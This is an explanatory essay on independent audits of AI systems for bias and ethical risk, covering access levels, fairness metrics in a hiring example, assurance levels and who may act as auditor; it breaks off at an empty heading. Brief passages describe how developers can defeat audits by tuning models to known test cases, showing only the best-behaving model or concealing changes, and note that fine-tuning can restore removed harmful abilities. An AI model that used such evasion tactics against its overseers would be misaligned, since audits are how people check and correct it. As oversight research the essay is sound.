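# Independent evaluation of learning systems for bias and ethical risk: access, openness and evaluator qualifications

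## What an independent evaluation of a learning system is

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. Examples range from small classifiers that sort loan applications into two groups to large language models. Because such a system picks up patterns from its data, it can treat groups of people unequally without anyone intending it, and its developers may not notice. An independent evaluation is an assessment by people who can choose their methods, interpret their findings and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources.

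Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define the term in nearly those words and add two conditions: evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep assessing. They treat all three as necessary, since one can be present without the others. An evaluator that is free to publish may lose the borrowed computing power it depends on, and a well-equipped one may be restricted in what it can say.

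The developer builds the system and the deployer, often a different organisation, uses it on people. The developer might be a software firm that sells a model for screening job applications, and the deployer a supermarket chain that uses the model on its applicants. An evaluator may need both to cooperate, because the firm has the model and its training data, while the supermarket knows who applied and who got an interview.

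An evaluation also depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that failures can come from the way data reach a model or from the way people act on its output. For example, a model that screens job applicants may appear unbiased when tested alone, even if the recruiters who read its shortlist appear biased.

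### Audits and the parties who carry them out

An audit is an evaluation that checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Writers differ over what else the word should imply. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under EU law, accepts any empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, before or after deployment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter and requires the auditor to have formal access and reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A newspaper that tests a hiring tool from outside has conducted an audit only under the first paper's definition.

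Evaluators are usually classified by their ties to the developer. Developers carry out first-party evaluations of their own systems, their contractors or customers carry out second-party evaluations, and outsiders with no such ties carry out third-party evaluations.

Sources differ on whether a consultant hired by the developer counts as a third party, so the phrase "third-party audit" on a report's cover does not show who paid for the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* puts consultants, including the big accounting firms, in the second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them "external" auditors and reserves "third-party" for those the organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to organise third-party audits, the third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically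 for the audit, though the paper acknowledges that some people would not call a paid consultant external at all. The assurance framework classes the work of outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest, meaning ties that give an evaluator a reason to prefer one conclusion.

First-party evaluation still has value. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which collected public comments on AI accountability, noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that developers have ready access to the material and that their internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

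### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can see varies a great deal, and the field has borrowed its vocabulary for this from software testing.

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. With a hiring model, that means submitting applications and reading "pass" or "reject".
- **Grey-box access** adds some intermediate information, such as the score or probability behind each decision.
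- **White-box access** opens the model's internals to inspection. These include its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the values it computes on the way from a given input to an output.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, documentation, logs, staff and decision records. It is a separate dimension, since an evaluator can have the documents without the weights or the weights without the documents.

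The last term comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose four categories are the most common reference point. Other papers define the colour terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access for an investigator of an AI incident as having the deployer's logs, prompts and configuration, but not the model's weights or training data. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, note that some people say "white-box" when the evaluator sees only logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoid this problem by treating access as a scale that starts with the bare output, moves to the logits and then goes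 inward one layer of the network at a time. Because usage varies, readers learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the evaluator could see.

### A hiring example and two measures of bias

Suppose that a model screens applications for a job. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the model passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women to the interview stage. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 30% for men and 21% for women. (Assume for now that the records give everyone's sex correctly and that the difference is no accident of sampling.)

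There are two common ways to express the disparity. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the rates:

0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group:

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The gap in pass rates and the impact ratio can give quite different impressions. A model that passed 90% of men and 81% of women would have a gap of 0.09 and an impact ratio of 0.90. If it passed 10% of men and 1% of women, the gap would still be 0.09, but the ratio would fall to 0.10, meaning a man would be ten times as likely as a woman to pass.

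Goyal and colleagues define the gap as the difference between two groups' average predictions. This equals the difference in selection rates when every prediction is a yes or a no. When the evaluator averages scores instead, the two differences may not match, because two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the cut-off. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat a gap in scores as a proxy for a gap in decisions.

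In the United States, the traditional test for whether a disparity in employment is too large is the four-fifths rule. It comes from 1978 guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, applies to hiring tests of every kind. Under the 2024 text of the EEOC's guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 30% is 24%, so the women's rate of 21% is below the threshold.

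The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb with exceptions. A smaller disparity can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger disparity may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual. A ratio of 0.70 also does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer can still defend the procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts job performance.

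The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes, whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC then announced plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The article adds that the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, is unchanged and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate impact provisions in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few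 existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. An evaluator can compute the impact ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, but it is uncertain whether US federal agencies will act on a figure below 0.80.

### Why the criterion has to come before the test

Selection rates take no account of who was qualified. Suppose now that somebody knows which applicants could do the job, and that the 2,000 applications break down like this:

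| Group | Applied | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Unqualified men | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| All men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Qualified women | 220 | 132 | 60% |
| Unqualified women | 780 | 78 | 10% |
| All women | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

The model wrongly rejects 40% of the qualified and wrongly passes 10% of the unqualified among both women and men. It therefore satisfies the criterion that Pitsiorlas and colleagues call equal opportunity, which requires qualified members of each group to pass at the same rate. The impact ratio is still 0.70 because a larger share of the men in this pool are qualified.

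The developer could not equalize selection rates and keep error rates equal. To raise the women's selection rate to 30%, the model would have to pass 90 more women, but it rejected only 88 qualified women. If it passed all 88 and two unqualified women, it would reject no qualified women while still rejecting 40% of qualified men.

The conflict is general. If a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the model passes a share *t* of the group's qualified people and a share *f* of its unqualified people, the group's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which here is 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09. That difference is zero only if the same share of each group is qualified or if the model passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it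 useless.

A third criterion is that a pass should mean the same thing for everyone. Of the men who passed, 80% are qualified (240 of 300), compared with only 63% of the women who passed (132 of 210). Someone who applies this criterion could argue that the model is too lenient towards women. The same table can therefore support a finding of bias against women, no bias, or bias in their favour.

US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each racial group. Both claims could be true of the same data because they concerned different fairness criteria.

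An evaluator who chooses the criterion after seeing the numbers can therefore pick whichever one gives the verdict they want. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* advises starting from the social or policy goal and working out which statistical property would serve it. The choice also determines what evidence the evaluator needs. Comparing selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group, but comparing error rates requires a reliable record of who was qualified. If that record comes from the ratings of managers who undervalued women, a test for equal error rates will reflect the managers' bias.

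### Bias and ethical risk

The kind of bias in the hiring example can be measured once someone has set the criterion and the tolerance. Ethical risk is a wider concept, the chance that a system will wrong or harm people in ways that a comparison between groups does not capture. Adan and colleagues list ethical risk assessment separately from bias auditing.

One such risk is a loss of autonomy. Burrows warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Those applicants, men and women alike, cannot contest the decision or learn what to change. Another risk is harm to people outside the test. If many employers buy the same model, a person it misjudges may be shut out of a whole line of work, and an evaluation of one employer's applicants will not reveal this. A model's purpose may also be unacceptable. No employer should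 use a model that screens out applicants likely to join a trade union, even if it passes men and women at identical rates, with a gap of zero and an impact ratio of 1.00.

Measurement helps with these questions but cannot settle them. An evaluator can count how many rejected applicants received a reason, or how many appeals succeeded, but must then judge whether the number is good enough. NTIA's list of audit questions includes whether the system is fit for its purpose, whether its risks have fallen "to a sufficient degree", and whether the organisation adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities, and there is no formula for what counts as sufficient or adequate.

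The two overlap somewhat, since picking a fairness criterion is a moral choice. Casper and colleagues also caution that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. For example, a hiring model might mark down every applicant who took a career break to raise children, but keep up the number of women it selects by favouring women who did not.

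### What a result depends on

Whether the question is bias or ethical risk, an outsider's answer is only as good as the circumstances in which the outsider worked. Six conditions matter most:

- access to enough of the system to answer the question;
- data that are relevant, reliable and sufficient;
- openness to review on the developer's side, including over scope, time and publication;
- independence from anyone with a stake in the conclusion;
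- competence in the methods and in the field where the system operates;
- accountability for the quality of the work.

When one of these conditions fails, the evaluation may still produce a report, but the same words in it mean something different. Suppose three evaluators each report that they found no bias in a hiring model. Only the first report is evidence about the model. That evaluator had complete applicant records and calculated an impact ratio of 0.97. The second received the model's decisions without the applicants' sex, so could not compare men with women. The third calculated a ratio of 0.70, but the contract allowed the developer to remove findings before publication.

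This is why Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. NTIA also demands that auditors disclose their scope and methodology. The same applies even to the bias audits of automated hiring tools that New York City requires by law.

It also helps if an evaluator can report a result as inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed fairness audits in which the auditor queries the model one case at a time and stops once there is sufficient evidence that the disparity is either within the permitted tolerance or above it. If the auditor reaches the query limit first, the audit is inconclusive. In their experiments, this happened often with models whose disparity was close to the tolerance, where the verdict is most likely to be contested. An evaluator who had to choose between "biased"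 and "not biased" would have misreported many of those cases.

Under the EEOC's guidelines, federal agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has not kept the required data on how its selection procedure affects different groups. They may do so only if the employer has fewer workers from a group than would be expected from the relevant labour market.

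## Three views of how far an evaluator must see into the system

Evaluators' access to a system depends largely on who they are. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users generally have only black-box access. Companies have become more secretive as competition has grown, which makes methods that need only outputs more attractive.

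People who want independent evaluation disagree about how much access evaluators need. Some think a sound verdict requires deep access to non-public information. Others would give evaluators only the access their question requires, because access can endanger trade secrets, privacy and security. Still others think scrutiny should not depend on the developer's permission, and they have developed methods that don't require it.

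Much recent writing on access concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and dangers such as help with biological weapons. Its reasoning about evidence mostly applies to bias as well.

### Deep access to non-public information

When Casper and colleagues made their case in January 2024, the field had no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and the known outside audits of leading models had relied on little more than queries. They feared that regulators would adopt this practice. Google had already claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

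Their central argument is that a single query can prove a failure exists, but no limited number of queries can prove there are none. Even if a thousand queries produce no failure, other inputs still might, and nobody can try them all. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. A developer who learns what the test contains can also correct the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

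An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to train away.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine a chatbot that might flatter its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. An evaluator who sees only the outputs can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not do this. An evaluator who also sees the activations can train a simpler model to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the guesses are no better than chance, the chatbot probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it. An evaluator could run the same test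 for applicants' sex in a hiring model. The inference could be wrong, since a better guessing model might succeed where the first one failed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists some techniques that apply more directly to bias. Gradient-based attribution ranks the features of an input by their influence on the decision, so an evaluator can see whether a sensitive attribute ranks high. Concept erasure removes a feature such as gender from the model's internal representation, and the evaluator then checks whether the model's decisions change. Measuring how much these techniques add to a good test of outputs requires experiments that compare levels of access.

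Proponents of deep access argue that evaluators should see documents and data as well as model weights. If a developer trained a model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, records of this will help an evaluator choose which social biases to test for. The developer's internal test results show an outsider what remains untested. Inspecting the data can also expose problems directly, as when researchers found hateful and sexual material, some of it related to child abuse, that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. Casper and colleagues add that a poor audit can do harm because it may falsely reassure regulators and the public.

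Such access creates a risk that an auditor will leak the model or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk to roughly the level they already accept from their own employees. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while auditors run their analyses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock model with mock data before submitting them to run on the real ones. For unrestricted access, the developer can host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities receive inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

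A small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to reveal much, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for developers to object to particular requests and get a ruling. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation in principle but consider it unfeasible for now.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Casper, turned the argument into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit and what the auditor has taken on trust. The paper covers the safety and security of frontier companies, including misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and social effects such as addiction to AI.

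They want auditors to examine the whole company because an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. The auditor may have tested only the model that behaves best. The company may have changed a filter or a setting since the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Audits of hiring software have the same weaknesses: a vendor could submit one version for audit while its clients run another, or a client could change the cut-off score after the audit.

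**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, sees logits and the reasoning the model writes before answering, and can switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although the logits would make it grey-box under Casper and colleagues' definition. The company also supplies written statements, an organisation chart and some interviews. An audit at this level can find glaring gaps between policy and documentation, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. It cannot detect deliberate concealment, because the auditor largely trusts what the company says.

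**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months at least. The auditor gets grey-box access to the main systems and sees samples of the training and testing logs, part of the training data, and records of decisions and past incidents. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, reruns some of the company's own evaluations, and checks that the model under audit is the one in use. The conclusions now rest mainly on direct evidence, which is enough to expose negligence or selective reporting of test results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

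**AAL-3, high assurance,** is a multi-year engagement in which the lead auditor has white-box access to every model, full training data, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. This should reveal most concealment, and the auditor's conclusion is highly likely to be true. It still depends on trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

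**AAL-4, very high assurance,** has no end date. Several independently selected teams inspect hardware, read logs that reveal tampering and make unannounced visits, aiming to catch even a determined and well-funded attempt at deception. This approach is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both achievable during 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

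Few sellers of hiring software could pay such sums, and a bias audit of one classifier should not need treaty-style inspections. The scheme's practice of stating what the auditor assumed would carry over more easily. In a bias report at something like AAL-1, the auditor would disclose that the vendor chose the version tested and described how clients use it. At something like AAL-2, the auditor would have checked both the version and the description.

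### Access fitted to the question

An evaluator who wants to compare two selection rates has no obvious need to see the model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, provides the most systematic argument for basing access on the question the audit is meant to answer. It treats an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes it possible to determine the required evidence in a few steps.

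The auditor begins with a presumption, for example that the model passes women and men at the same rate. Anyone who wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. The auditor then decides how often it would be tolerable to condemn a compliant model. From these choices, the auditor can work out statistically what evidence could overturn the presumption, and therefore what access is needed.

In the earlier hiring example, with 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap of nine percentage points is about 4.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance is a poor explanation. If the auditor had seen only 100 applicants of each sex, the same rates would give a gap of about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The auditor would then need data on more hiring decisions, which white-box access would not provide.

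If the presumption is instead that the developer followed good practice, or did not intend to exclude women, query results will not settle the matter, and the auditor needs documents and perhaps interviews. The presumption also affects a developer's incentive to give access. A developer gains by handing over little when a model counts as fair until someone proves otherwise, but thin evidence would hurt the developer if the model counted as biased until the developer showed otherwise.

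Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access keeps the code and data private, costs less than the alternatives and can be used before deployment, and auditors can repeat the same test after the developer retrains the model. They acknowledge that auditors will often need more, such as log probabilities, but think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

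*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a practising auditor's point-by-point reply to Casper and colleagues, defends a similar position. Mathbabe argues that the purpose of an audit is to decide whether something is going wrong. If a hospital's algorithm treats Black patients badly, the auditor reports that, and engineers can look for the cause. In mathbabe's view, an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest, with a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. Mathbabe does not mind if a model's internal reasoning is biased, provided that the model consistently passes a whole battery of discrimination tests.

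This is a strong reply where bias means unequal treatment of real people. It leaves open how an auditor can know that a model will still pass when next year's applicants differ from this year's. In a discussion below the post, mathbabe answers that constant monitoring is needed. The auditor's "black box" also includes all the historical data that the auditor can obtain from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. Obtaining those records is usually called outside-the-box access. So the dispute with Casper and colleagues is partly about which non-public material to demand, and this auditor values a complete record of past decisions more than the weights.

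Developers have their own version of the principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, published a report on outside assessment in August 2025 that mainly describes what its members do or are considering. It speaks for the companies under assessment, and it covers extreme risks rather than bias. The report distinguishes three functions, each with its own need for access:

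- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim of safety. They need the documentation, and for reruns a nearly identical version of the model.
- **Robustness** work applies methods that the assessor has chosen, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. It usually requires more extensive use of the model itself.
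- **Supplementation** lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for example a biosecurity specialist who helps to design a test.

For a hiring model, confirmation might mean recalculating the vendor's impact ratio from the vendor's records, and robustness might mean building a new set of applications. Supplementation could mean bringing in an employment psychologist, which may improve the vendor's testing. But the Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating claims than about building tests or adding capacity, so it is second-party work by the definitions used here.

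The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. There are good reasons for this, since a stolen model can do damage and job applicants did not expect strangers to read the personal information in their records. The Forum also acknowledges that a reviewer who sees only the methods will miss errors in how the developer ran the tests, and that a reviewer of documents sees the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation.

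In the Forum's account, developers decide what access is necessary, engaging assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. This is a problem because an assessor who suspects that a withheld document matters cannot prove it without reading the document. Brundage and colleagues also want access in proportion to the risk and the assurance sought, but they would have independent mediators settle disputes over access and let auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal.

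### Scrutiny without the developer's permission

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many US travel agents booked flights through SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the airline arranged the rankings so that its own flights often came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system for this purpose. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that travel agents and competitors noticed the pattern from outside, and that in 1984 the regulator required airlines to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

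Sandvig and colleagues draw on this history to argue that any algorithm may deserve public scrutiny, even if no one suspects a crime. They expect such audits to be adversarial, with the companies that have most to hide resisting hardest. They doubt that disclosure required by law, as with SABRE, would be enough. Experts who had the published part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed in public about what it did. A program's behaviour depends on its data, so an investigator has to run it and look at the results.

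Their starting point is the paired-application test, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the employment version, researchers write equivalent CVs that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the name "Emily" or "Lakisha", and randomly assign which version each employer receives. The employers do not know they are taking part, which breaks the usual rule of informed consent, and the test wastes some of their time. Scholars have generally accepted this because the evidence is so important.

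Suppose researchers send a man's and a woman's application to each of 500 employers. In 420 cases both applicants get the same answer, in 60 only the man gets an interview, and in 20 only the woman does. The man's success rate is higher by (60 − 20) ÷ 500, or 8 percentage points. If sex made no difference, the man would be favored in about 40 of the 80 split cases, with a standard deviation of √80 ÷ 2, or about 4.5. The observed 60 is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number.

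Because this method pairs equally qualified applicants, it isolates unequal treatment but can miss unequal outcomes. The hiring model in the earlier example passed qualified women and men at the same rate, so a paired test might find nothing despite the impact ratio of 0.70. It would also miss a rule that marks down career breaks if both CVs in every pair showed continuous employment.

Internet platforms call for far more tests than human testers can conveniently run, so Sandvig and colleagues describe several ways to collect the data:

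- **Data donated by users.** People answer questions about what a platform shows them, or share their searches and results through screenshots or a browser plug-in. The platform is undisturbed, but nothing is randomised, and the sample must include enough people from each group. Memory is unreliable, and many people will not share health or financial records.
- **Scraping.** A program requests pages repeatedly and stores the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. It suits public information, though it cannot easily show why a pattern exists.
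- **Automated test accounts.** Programs pose as users who differ in a chosen characteristic. Researchers can study sensitive matters such as poverty or HIV status without asking a real person to reveal anything. The false accounts may disturb the system if there are too many of them.
- **Paid or volunteer testers.** Real people carry out set tasks and pass on the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising approach, partly because a human user is less likely to break rules against automated access.

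Scraping and test accounts may breach a site's terms of service or US law on unauthorised computer access, so how much of this work researchers can do depends partly on their legal protection.

### Gender Shades and the second audit

One of the best-known bias audits of commercial AI needed no inside access. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three systems, from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It first examined two existing test sets and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. On such a set, a model can often misclassify darker-skinned women with little effect on its overall error rate. If women made up half of the remaining 13.8% in the second set, a model that misclassified 34.7% of them would add only about 2.4 percentage points to its overall error rate.

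Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, balanced by gender and skin type, and reported errors separately for four groups. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7%. The three systems' highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether publicity had changed anything. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and for darker-skinned women Raji and Buolamwini found a drop of 17.7 to 30.4 points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named:

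| Company | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that public naming pushed companies to act. No developer had a chance to limit the scope or block the results. However, the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have already had better versions in development. Casper and colleagues' warning about tests that developers know in advance applies here as well, since a company could improve its score on a familiar benchmark by more than it improved its product, and only a test on new faces could rule that out.

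The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the companies sold their classifiers through APIs and each photograph came with a reliable answer to compare against the output. A supermarket's hiring model has no public API, and outsiders do not know which applicants could have done the job. *Outsider Oversight* treats third-party scrutiny as a whole ecosystem to be designed, which is a broader project than finding a test for each product.

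### The facts in dispute

How much access an evaluator needs depends on how often a model passes careful tests of its outputs despite having a bias that its weights, training data or documents would have revealed. Casper and colleagues are right to demand more than queries if this is common and the bias later harms people, but mathbabe's complete decision records may be enough if it is rare or if monitoring catches the harm early. Researchers could test this by planting known biases in models and giving several teams different levels of access.

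The views also rest on different assumptions about how candid developers are. An auditor at AAL-1 relies on the company's description of its own system, and an assessor who receives only the minimum necessary access also does so to some extent. This reliance is acceptable if the tested version is usually the one in use and the withheld documents are usually irrelevant. Audits that began with limited access and later obtained more would show how often the extra access changed the conclusions.

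Secure access is also unproven on real systems. Brundage and colleagues report a trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip, to let the developer and evaluator each keep their material private. The trial has so far covered only small systems that are not in production. If the technique works at full scale, confidentiality will be a much weaker reason to refuse evaluators access.

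Evaluators who would proceed without permission don't yet know how many of the systems that affect people's lives they can test. Anyone could send a photograph to the face classifiers, but nobody seems to have counted how many hiring, lending or medical models an outsider could test in the same way, or how much of their bias such tests would reveal.

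## Three views of who is entitled to judge

An accounting firm, a group of rejected applicants and a newspaper could all calculate the same impact ratio for a hiring model, and an employer might still take only the accounting firm seriously. Access determines what evaluators can find out, but not whose findings should count. Some people want evaluation to become a regulated profession, like financial auditing. Others want authority to rest with the people a system affects and with local evaluators. A third group of critics thinks an audit is sometimes the wrong response, because somebody should refuse the system or a public authority should make the decision.

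### Evaluation as a regulated profession

Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on auditors whose competence someone else has checked. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees those auditors. Job applicants are no better able to inspect a hiring model, and they have much less reason to trust the people who inspect it.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, asked people working in AI evaluation whether making it a profession would help. They held 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The interviewees came from audit firms, organisations that test models, standards bodies, and providers of training or certification. Some had a stake in the answer, including the heads of ForHumanity and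 Babl AI, which both train and certify auditors.

Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of accreditation or certification. Accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent, and certification is the equivalent for individual practitioners. Their main argument was that clients currently have little information to help them choose an auditor, and that a credential would help filter out incompetent ones. Practitioners would also have a credential they could lose. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified auditors who broke the profession's rules.

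A profession would also need common standards, and many interviewees wanted these for their own sake. With shared standards, a regulator can compare two hiring models audited by different firms, and an auditor can more easily show that an unwelcome finding is not just a personal opinion. One interviewee wanted compulsory annual audits, arguing that companies will prepare for a check they expect every year.

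The same people had serious doubts about how this would work:

- They did not agree on who should do the certifying, and many suggested their own organisation.
- Clients may be unable to tell a demanding certificate from a decorative one. Experienced auditors have little reason to get one, so a certificate could even become the mark of a beginner.
- Certificates may go out of date as models and laws change. Someone with a general certificate might also feel qualified to assess a medical or financial system without knowing the field.
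- Standards can reward paperwork. One auditor complained that a company could comply with parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, by doing either very little or an enormous amount.
- Demanding rules may hand the market to the largest firms. One interviewee thought this had mostly happened already with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

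The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but they cannot show that certified auditors find more bias than uncertified ones. Testing that would require giving both groups the same systems to examine. Groves and colleagues also did not set out to interview people affected by AI decisions, who might have cared less about credentials and more about whether an audit changed anything.

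The best reply to this view is that a licence does not remove the pressures on the person who holds it. *Outsider Oversight* points to clear precedents in other fields of auditors who were compromised because the organisation they audited had selected, paid or employed them. An exam in statistics and employment law would not have prevented this. Another concern is who would run the profession. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. If these interests set the entry requirements, the requirements may serve established firms better than job applicants.

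Licensing could also exclude some of the people who have found the most problems. Reporters and academics carried out the best-known bias audits, including those of COMPAS and the face classifiers, without a licence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to oversight in the EU. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked 152 people in and around the field to rank 13 possible regulatory measures. Formal accreditation of auditors came last for 75 of them, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A low rank is not the same as opposition, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend considering accreditation, provided that it does not lock out independent researchers, journalists and community groups.

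The same survey suggests that auditors can also earn trust by publishing their work. When respondents named the best auditors in the field, everyone mentioned by more than one person had published at least one audit. However, the survey's three authors drew up the list of people to survey, and two of them, Raji and Buolamwini, were among those named. Publishing a method lets readers check it for themselves, but only if they have the expertise.

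Defenders of licensing can answer that it need only cover audits with legal consequences, leaving everyone else free to investigate. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *AI auditing*, a survey of how different kinds of organisation audit AI. They say that auditors who carry out legally required audits should ideally be certified or otherwise qualified and answer to an outside body, while voluntary outsiders choose their own targets and methods. This compromise seems sensible, but companies already find it easy to ignore voluntary outsiders, and would have one more reason to ignore them if they lacked a licence.

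### Authority for the people affected

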